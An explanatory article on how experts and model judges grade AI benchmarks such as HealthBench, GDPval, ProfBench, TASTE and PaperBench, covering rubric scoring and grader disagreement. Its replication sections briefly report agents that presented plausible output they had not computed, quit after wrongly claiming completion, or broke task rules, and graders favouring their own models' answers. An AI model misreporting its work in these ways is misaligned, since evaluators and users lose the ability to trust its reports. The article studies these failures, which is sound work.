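Penalties are subtracted from a reply's score but don't count towards the maximum, so a score can fall below zero. The order of the middle two rows is debatable. The reply that sends the user to hospital might save a life, yet it scores less than half as much as the one that only explains the symptoms. If the penalty were 4 points instead of 8, the hospital reply would score 6/15, or 40%, and rank higher. The physician who sets the points decides such cases before any model responds.

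### Checking the model that does the marking

HealthBench's scores are only as good as GPT-4.1's marks, so its developers compared those marks with physicians' marks on the same criteria. They used a measure called macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the physicians also gave, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gave. F1 combines the two:

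F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro F1 is the average of the two. A grader therefore can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. In the earlier invented example of 100 drug reports, grader B matched grader A on 70 of 80 passes but only 10 of 20 fails. If A's verdicts are the ground truth, B's F1 is 0.875 for passes and 0.5 for fails, which makes a macro F1 of 0.69. A grader that passed every report would have a macro F1 of 0.44.

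As a grader on HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own graders against this figure. The score is far better than a grader would get by marking every criterion as met, but a grader with this score can still get many individual criteria wrong. How good the score is also depends on how closely two physicians agree with each other, and they can differ when a criterion is open to interpretation.

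### HealthBench scores and a successor

Early results from OpenAI ranged from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives 67.2% for GPT-5. These figures are average shares of the available points, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were safe to follow.

OpenAI also published a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. On this version, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and o3 scored 92.8%. The gap between the models was much smaller than on the full rubrics, where a criterion may reflect only one physician's view.

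In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that uses conversations between clinicians and chatbots. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and long replies lose points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the first results. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched with the benchmark, scored 59.0. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5%, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI warns that these scores aren't comparable with those in Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic calculates its scores differently.

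The physicians' score of 43.7 means that their replies earned less than half of the rubric points. It isn't evidence that most of the replies were bad medicine. A doctor writing for another doctor may leave out things they both know, and replies earn no points for what they omit. OpenAI designed the test, supplied the model that grades it and makes the product that scored highest, so the result would be more convincing if an outside grader reproduced it.

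### Choosing between two anonymous pieces of work

Another OpenAI benchmark, GDPval, uses direct comparison. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, mechanical engineers and film editors. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Each professional wrote tasks based on real work and produced the finished document, spreadsheet or design each one called for. A task took a professional about seven hours on average, and at least three reviewers checked each task.

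Grading used 220 of these tasks. Other experts from the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them the professional's. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, with 47.6%.

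The comparisons were not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from filenames but left the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name, so an expert who knew these patterns could guess which piece came from a model.

Counting ties as successes also raises the score at which a model equals a professional. If the two are equally good and experts call 10% of comparisons a tie, each wins 45%, so the model's share of wins and ties is 55%. A model at 50% would still be slightly behind.

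### How often GDPval's graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement is therefore 0 when two experts prefer opposite sides, and 0.5 when one sees a tie and the other picks a winner. By this measure, agreement between two experts who graded the same piece averaged 71%.

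The researchers also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures include some agreement by chance, so the five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of another expert. If there were no ties and each side won half the comparisons, chance agreement would be 50%. Two experts would then beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16, about three-quarters as much.

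The 66% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader often couldn't handle, for example because they required internet access. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers point to other evidence that models favour their own answers. The same bias could affect scores when GPT-5.4 grades OpenAI's models on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the grader experimental and says the company doesn't use it to replace experts.

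Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Graders agree less as models approach professional standards, which is when their verdicts matter most.

### GDPval in 2026

Scores rose quickly after the first round. The 2026 figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
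|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (first round, 2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Scores this high may be close to the most the test can measure. Suppose each expert has the same chance of picking the better piece on every task, and there are no ties. Two experts would then agree 71% of the time if that chance were about 82%, and a model that was better than the professional on every task would win only about 82% of the comparisons. The real limit is probably higher, because ties count in the model's favour and experts make fewer mistakes when one piece is clearly better. Even so, the difference between 83.0% and 84.9% is weak evidence of which model does better work.

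One way around this limit is to compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does this with GDPval's tasks and converts the results of blind comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points, and on the usual Elo scale a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The leaderboard lists only models, so it doesn't show how they compare with professionals. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July, it reported this kind of rating but no new score against professionals.

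### Rubrics for research and professional reports

Tests built on long reports would be more useful to an investor who wants to know whether a model can write a sound report on a heart drug. Two such tests, ProfBench and ResearchRubrics, use rubrics but define "expert" differently.

For ProfBench, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia recruited 38 people with professional knowledge of physics, chemistry, finance or consulting. Most had a PhD or an MBA, and the rest had related degrees and work experience. They wrote 80 tasks like those they might give a junior colleague, such as a memo on how a vaccine charity raised money on capital markets. For each of their tasks, they then wrote 15 to 60 criteria and marked reports by three models against them, without help from a language model. Reviewers in the same field checked each stage and asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria.

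Wang, Jung and colleagues had two more experts repeat 1,127 of the marks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.912, which is close to perfect. GDPval's experts agreed much less often, but they had a harder question to answer. ProfBench's kappa measures agreement only on whether a response meets a given criterion, such as whether a memo mentions a certain risk to a credit rating. Two finance graduates can easily agree on that but may still disagree on whether the memo is any good, or on whether that risk deserved a criterion.

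A model judge then marked reports by other models. GPT-5 scored highest, with 65.9% of the weighted points overall, 80.0% in consulting and 49.3% in physics. For the three models that the experts had also marked, the judge's total scores were within 1.3 points of the experts'. Its error rate on individual criteria was much higher, but many of the errors cancelled out in the totals.

ResearchRubrics tests "deep research" products, which search the web and write long reports. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gathered 101 requests on subjects from business planning to history, with 2,593 rubric criteria. Their experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were good at designing tasks. They chose only areas they knew, but did not have to be specialists in each topic. One expert drafted a request and its rubric, a second worked with the first to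 revise them, and a third reviewed the result. This level of expertise may be enough for consumer questions, but a capable engineer's rubric for the heart drug report could easily omit something every cardiologist would look for.

The scoring formula matches HealthBench's, except that a partly met criterion earns half its points. In the chest pain example, a reply that urged emergency care, partly explained the symptoms and suggested driving alone would score (10 + 2.5 − 8)/15, or 30%. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's product 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without half marks, each score fell by six to eight percentage points. Between 45% and 50% of the failures came from missing something that the request implied but didn't state, or from listing facts without connecting them.

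Nine human graders marked all 303 reports, so the researchers could test how best to write a criterion for a model judge. The judges' macro F1 against the human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only options were "met" and "not met", and 0.53 to 0.57 when half marks were also allowed. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by one to four points. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points, probably because the new wording changed what the criteria required.

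Longer reports also tended to score higher on ResearchRubrics, with a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Google and OpenAI products. A longer report has more chances to satisfy a criterion, so the correlation does not necessarily reflect a bias. ProfBench tested the effect of length more directly by having GPT-5 write longer and shorter reports. The model's score rose by only 1.1 points when the reports were about a third longer and fell by 3.0 when they were about a third shorter.

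### Lawyers who used both methods

None of these benchmarks can show which method is better, because each applies its own method to different work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly by having 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, grade work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a client interview.

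For the comparison, the researchers needed work whose order of quality was known without using either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers. Court results would not have given a reliable order, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad.

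For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one from each level. The lawyer either scored all three on a rubric written by other legal experts or chose the better answer in each possible pair. The two methods alternated from task to task.

| | Choosing between two | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
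| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would put the higher-level answer ahead 50% of the time, so the rubric scores were only slightly better than guessing. The rank correlation measures how well the order of the three levels matches the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The difference is larger on this measure because it pools the judgements of about 17 lawyers per task, and pooling helps much more when individual judgements are well above chance. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

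The rubrics did poorly mainly because answers from different levels earned the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Total scores varied widely, so the lawyers weren't simply giving every answer high marks.

Choosing between two answers recovered the intended order more often than the rubrics did, but part of that lead may come from a preference for length, since the better answers were usually longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back for 300 comparisons in which the weaker answer had been regenerated to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preference method's advantage over guessing. Removing that share from the main result would leave a success rate of about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%, which they didn't adjust for length. Some of what this removes may be real quality, though,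 because thorough legal work often has to be longer.

The rubrics were also at a disadvantage because experts wrote them to check the content of a legal answer, before anyone had chosen the six qualities that the researchers told Claude to vary. A rubric written around those qualities might have done much better. The study gives good reason to doubt that a rubric works just because experts wrote it, but weaker reason to think that rubrics in general are worse.

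### What a rubric leaves out and what a preference hides

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. A report on the heart drug could describe an invented trial and still meet every criterion, if none of them covered fabrication. Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey addressed this problem in a benchmark of legal work. Its current version gives no credit to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if the document meets every criterion. Some qualities are also hard to write criteria for. An experienced lawyer may recognise a persuasive argument at once but struggle to say in advance what would make it persuasive.

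The total score also doesn't show whether a report that earns 60% lacks something essential or only lacks polish. ResearchRubrics labels each criterion as mandatory or optional so that readers can tell these cases apart.

A preference alone doesn't show how large the difference was or what caused it. When OpenAI asked more experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of the ratings, the expert judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3% where the expert judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. GDPval's main score counts all of these equally as losses. It also can't show whether the winner was good enough to use, since an expert who sees two poor reports still has to rank them.

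Experts' written reasons recover some of this information. In GDPval, they showed that Gemini and Grok often lost because they ignored instructions or failed to deliver a promised file, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Telling GPT-5 to check its layout and avoid needless length, among other things, raised its win rate by about five points. A client may well care about a broken slide, but an investor who saw only the higher win rate could easily assume that the model's analysis had improved.

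The two methods can also be combined. In a later version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that their automated grader receives a rubric along with the two pieces of work it compares. Human experts could also use a rubric as a reminder of what to check, then choose the better piece overall. Yang and colleagues suggest this approach for future work but did not test it.

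## How much experts disagree, and why

HealthBench and GDPval both rely on experts' verdicts, but experts often disagree about the same work. In GDPval, two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The remedy depends on why they disagree. A second cardiologist can catch a mistake, such as a page of the heart drug report that the first one misread, but can't settle a question of judgment, such as how cautious advice to investors should be.

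### Physicians marking the same replies

When OpenAI tested HealthBench's automated grader, it collected physicians' marks for comparison. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, such as whether the reply tells the user to get emergency care. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

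Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds high, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore about

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This approximation treats every case as having two graders, which is true of 94.1% of them, and assumes that all physicians are equally generous.

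The second assumption is reasonable. Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the marks, a measure of how much they differ, into three parts. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for 2.4%. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, since some are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case or unexplained. Two physicians can pass the same share of replies and still disagree about which ones should pass. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

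The 81.8% includes differences between replies that both physicians noticed, because the statistical model had no separate term for the quality of each reply, so it isn't the share of marks in dispute. The kappa estimate implies that, roughly, two physicians marking the same case have 36% of the variance in common. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that, which leaves about 20 points for differences between replies that physicians agree on. The rest of the 81.8, about 60 points, reflects individual physicians' reactions to individual cases.

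Some of those 60 points may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but nobody knows how much, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Very little predicted which cases the physicians would disagree on. Medical specialty, reply length and the wording of the criterion were all weak predictors. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones, but this pattern is partly a result of the method, because the same marks were used to measure both quality and disagreement.

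Missing information was a more useful clue to why experts disagreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by what was uncertain about them, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

| What was uncertain in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| Only matters that medicine itself can't settle | 13.4% |
| Something that more context or clearer wording could settle | 28.0% |

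Suppose a parent asks whether a child's fever is dangerous but doesn't mention the child's age. A physician who pictures a five-year-old may accept a reassuring reply that alarms a physician who pictures a newborn. When the medical evidence itself is mixed, both physicians may know this and agree that it belongs in a good reply. Such agreement would explain why real medical uncertainty did not raise disagreement.

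Missing context still explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison used existing conversations, and nobody added missing details such as the child's age and asked the physicians again, so it is unknown how much doing so would reduce disagreement.

### Safety researchers judging research proposals

Physicians share a body of medical knowledge, but experts have less to rely on when comparing proposals for AI safety research, which tries to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how experts judge which of two such proposals is better, to find out whether models could take over some of this judging. The study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.

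Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a safety system that its designers had never tested for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and everyone could revise their scores.

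To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair rather than their partner's, because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree whether or not either has learned anything. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
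| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% of 70 comparisons to 68% of 58. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers could also change their stated confidence after talking, so some of the rise may come from people who stopped reporting strong confidence, which removed their judgements from this group.

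Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' scores from before the discussion, which gave 57%. They conclude that discussion adds something averaging can't. That is plausible, since one partner can point out a sentence the other missed, but these samples are too small to establish it.

### The final test and the models' scores

For the benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The team also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave many more pairs, and used each proposal at most ten times. This left 92 pairs.

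Researchers from outside the labeller's discussion agreed with these answers on 77% of the 85 pairs where their scores weren't tied. The two outside scores for a pair often came from different people, one of whom might score more generously. Agreement rises to 83% on pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals, according to the post that announced *TASTE*, but there are only 50 such pairs. Removing four proposals that appear ten times each lowers it to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test partly measures how well others can predict that person's taste.

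The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, narrowly better than guessing. The other 18 were indistinguishable from guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

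The 60% and 77% figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. A reader raised this under the post, and an author replied that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Researchers working alone agreed with one another only 53% of the time across all proposals. They had about ten minutes per proposal, and the models also had little time to think.

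### What filtering for agreement keeps

The filters selected pairs using one person's confidence and scores, without checking whether others agreed, and agreement from other researchers rose as a result. If confidence meant nothing, agreement would have stayed near 50%. The researchers therefore share some sense of what makes a proposal good.

However, the filters keep few cases. After discussion, both researchers had a preference in 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Requiring strong confidence leaves 58, and also requiring a two-point gap leaves 18, or about 6%.

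Some of the discarded disagreements were surely mistakes. The team recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know of earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A filter that removes misreadings also removes these cases, even though both researchers may have understood the proposal.

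Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which lead to good research, so the study can't show that the filtered answers are true. Filtering probably mostly keeps easy cases with fewer careless errors. These cases are good for exposing a grader who can't tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they are little help in testing whether a grader can choose between two strong ones, which is the choice an investor with two competent reports on the heart drug would face.

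### Disagreement as error

Evaluators usually treat disagreement as error. On this view each piece of work has a right score, each expert's score misses it by a random amount, and averaging makes the misses cancel. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average from k graders:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single grader, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the pieces of work. If we use HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 in place of r, two graders together have a reliability of 0.53, and six have a reliability of 0.77. An evaluator with enough money could therefore reach almost any level of reliability by hiring more graders.

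The formula assumes that graders would all give the same score if they made no mistakes. It also measures only how closely a panel's scores would match those of another panel of the same kind, and both panels could be wrong.

### Disagreement as a real difference

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, argue that some experts would disagree even if none of them made a mistake. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or ADHD. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately rated eight qualities from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more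 on replies about suicide than on replies about ADHD.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and said in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2.

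Averaging these scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view. By the formula above, 32 graders would bring reliability on boundaries to 0.75. But they would mainly give a more precise estimate of how many psychiatrists hold each view, and the average would still depend on who was on the panel.

Three people are too few to show how common these views are. The low reliability may also be partly due to one psychiatrist's scores, which averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on both scales for potential harm and so left little variation for graders to agree on.

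Better criteria might also have prevented part of the dispute. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters graded replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. The raters reached substantial agreement although they were not specialists, which suggests that precise criteria make grading easier to repeat. As with ProfBench's rubrics, though, agreement on whether a reply meets a criterion can hide disagreement about whether that criterion should be included.

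### Panel size, discussion and reporting

Some disagreements between graders come from errors and others from differences in judgment. In the TASTE discussions, for example, some came from misread proposals and others from different views on how much novelty matters. An evaluator therefore needs to find out why graders disagree before deciding how many to hire.

If graders disagree because of error, adding graders and averaging their scores will help. Discussion will also help if graders first record their own scores, because the evaluator can then see who changed their mind and why. If they disagree because their values differ, the evaluator should recruit people who hold each of the main views and publish how they split. Discussion can still bring out the standard each person applies, but pressing for consensus would hide disagreement that users need to know about. Someone who commissions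 a mental health chatbot, for example, may prefer to choose between the strict and the lenient standard rather than receive a blend of the two. If graders disagree because the question lacks context, as with the child's fever, the simplest remedy is to add the child's age.

With two graders per item, the usual number in HealthBench, an evaluator who sees a split can't know whether one physician holds an unusual view or the profession is divided. Two physicians chosen at random will disagree 18% of the time even if 90% of physicians would pass the reply, and 50% of the time if only half would.

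With a fixed budget, more graders per item means fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this trade-off by repeatedly resampling existing ratings. Differences between systems looked less statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between raters. Collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to get a clear result, especially with measures that use the whole spread of ratings instead of only the most common one. Few datasets were suitable for the study because public benchmarks often don't record which rater gave which score, though evaluators could publish anonymous rater labels with almost no extra effort.

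Graders sometimes disagree about individual scores but agree about which system is better. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (the 2026 audiology study) compared AI and human consultations on simulated hearing cases. Its four raters agreed only moderately on scores, but when the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI's scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs. When the researchers left out each rater in turn, the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points, so no single rater produced the result. This check can't detect a bias that all four share, such as a preference for longer answers.

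### When the experts' answer is wrong

Physics problems with definite answers can be used to check the experts themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. The team went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answers to those problems all matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

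Chandra and colleagues describe this second look only for answers that differed from the key. Rechecking only these answers can inflate a score, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key goes unnoticed. The risk is small here because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and a model and a specialist are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number unless they made the same error. The team also found, after its final runs, that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and it accepted the alternatives that models had used.

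Wrong answer keys are common in older physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent model errors across six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grading method and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Many of the faulty questions lacked an assumption needed to determine the answer, much like the HealthBench conversations with missing context.

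For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt, so these counts don't give the error rate of physics questions in general. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, written by subject experts, they discarded 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of that rise comes from dropping questions the model had failed, while faulty questions on which it happened to match the answer key stayed in. The reviewers could also see the model's answer while they judged the key, and a fluent derivation may have swayed some of them.

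When a model is right and its graders are wrong, that is much harder to prove for open-ended work. A physicist can redo a calculation line by line, but no calculation shows which of two research proposals is better. On 16 of the TASTE pairs, most of the outside comparisons went against the official answer. Fable 5 also went against the official answer on about seven of those pairs, and the benchmark counted each as an error.

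### Why agreement doesn't establish correctness

Experts in one field learn from the same textbooks and often read the same studies, so they can make the same mistake. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Suppose every cardiologist on a panel has read the same overoptimistic review and puts the heart drug's chance of success 15 points too high. Their individual errors, which are independent, add a further spread with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected squared error of the average of k cardiologists is then

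15² + 20²/k

| Cardiologists on the panel | Typical error of the average | Spread between panels of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 18.0 points | 10 points |
| 16 | 15.8 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 15.1 points | 2 points |

Two panels of 100 would give almost the same forecast, and both would be about 15 points too high. An evaluator who looked only at their agreement would become more confident as the panels grew, even though adding members beyond 16 would hardly improve the forecast. The trial investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues shared an error of about this size, with forecasts about 16 points too high on average. Surveying more investigators would not have revealed the error, which became visible only when the trial results came out.

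## Replication as a test of claimed results

Repeating a piece of work can sometimes expose a mistake that all the experts on a panel share, which adding more experts can't do. Researchers apply this check to AI in two ways. They ask AI systems to repeat published human research with known results, and they try to repeat findings that AI systems present as new.

### Three kinds of repetition

Suppose the model's analysis in the heart drug report found that this family of drugs prevents three more heart attacks per 100 patients over 65 than per 100 younger patients.

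One statistician runs the model's code on the same data and also gets three, so the number is not a typing error or an invention. A second statistician, who hasn't seen the code, writes a new program from the report's description of the method and gets 1.5 on the same data. When the two compare programs, they find that the model's code counted patients who dropped out as having had no heart attack, which the report never mentioned. A separate team then counts heart attacks in a new trial and finds a difference of 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero. The model may have compared thirty groups of patients and reported the most striking one. Repeating the analysis on the old data could not have revealed this, because the pattern was in that data.

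| What is repeated | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The original code on the original data | Misreported numbers, missing files, results that no code produced | Mistakes in the code, bad data, chance patterns |
| The analysis, with new code on the original data | Coding mistakes, choices the report left out | Bad data, chance patterns, flaws in the described method |
| The claim, on new data | Chance patterns, quirks of the original sample | Flaws that the new study shares |

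*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) follows common usage in calling the first two reproduction and the third replication. It also lists a check on whether a result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit behind *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), is developing a benchmark for that check.

The names of existing benchmarks don't follow this usage. ReplicationBench mostly tests reproduction, since agents work with the original paper's data. PaperBench also mainly tests whether agents can rebuild a study from its description, although they run the experiments afresh.

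### PaperBench and its successors

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. An agent is a language model that can write files and run commands on its own. Each agent had to write all the code for a paper's experiments from scratch. It could search the web but not use the paper's original code. The OpenAI team found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

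After an agent finished, the team ran its code on a fresh computer to separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in. A language model, o3-mini, then graded the attempt against a rubric for about $66, a job that could take a human expert tens of hours. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in all. Some criteria cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its results match the paper's.

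The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, the AI systems wrote code quickly in the first hour and then stopped improving. Most quit early because they wrongly concluded that they had finished or because they judged a problem unsolvable.

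Reported scores are now far higher. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, which appear in *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Code that looks right earns points even if its results are wrong, so these scores don't mean that the models matched about 90% of the published results. Scores also depend on the version of the test. On a cheaper version that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, but it reached only 26% on the full test, even with 36 hours.

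Newer tests in other sciences leave more room for improvement. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) has 93 tasks from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59.1% of the available credit, but it passed the 90% mark that counts as full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It was better at setting up a model of the problem (72.7%) than at validating the results (52.8%). Scores varied by field, from an average of 34.1% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84.3% on computational materials science.

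*PRBench* (March 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. Some agents produced plausible-looking output that they had not computed. Anyone who reran their code would have noticed this, but someone who only read the write-up might not have.

### Comparing numbers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) computes its main score without a grader. It has 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, and the answer to each task is one or more numbers. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). The hardest would take an expert several weeks. A program accepts an answer only if every number falls within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

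The best model in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%. When Ye and colleagues counted only the best of its repeated attempts, it scored 39%, so it could do many tasks that it couldn't do reliably. To measure how much models could score by remembering or guessing published values, they also had models answer without running code. The models got between 2% and 8% right.

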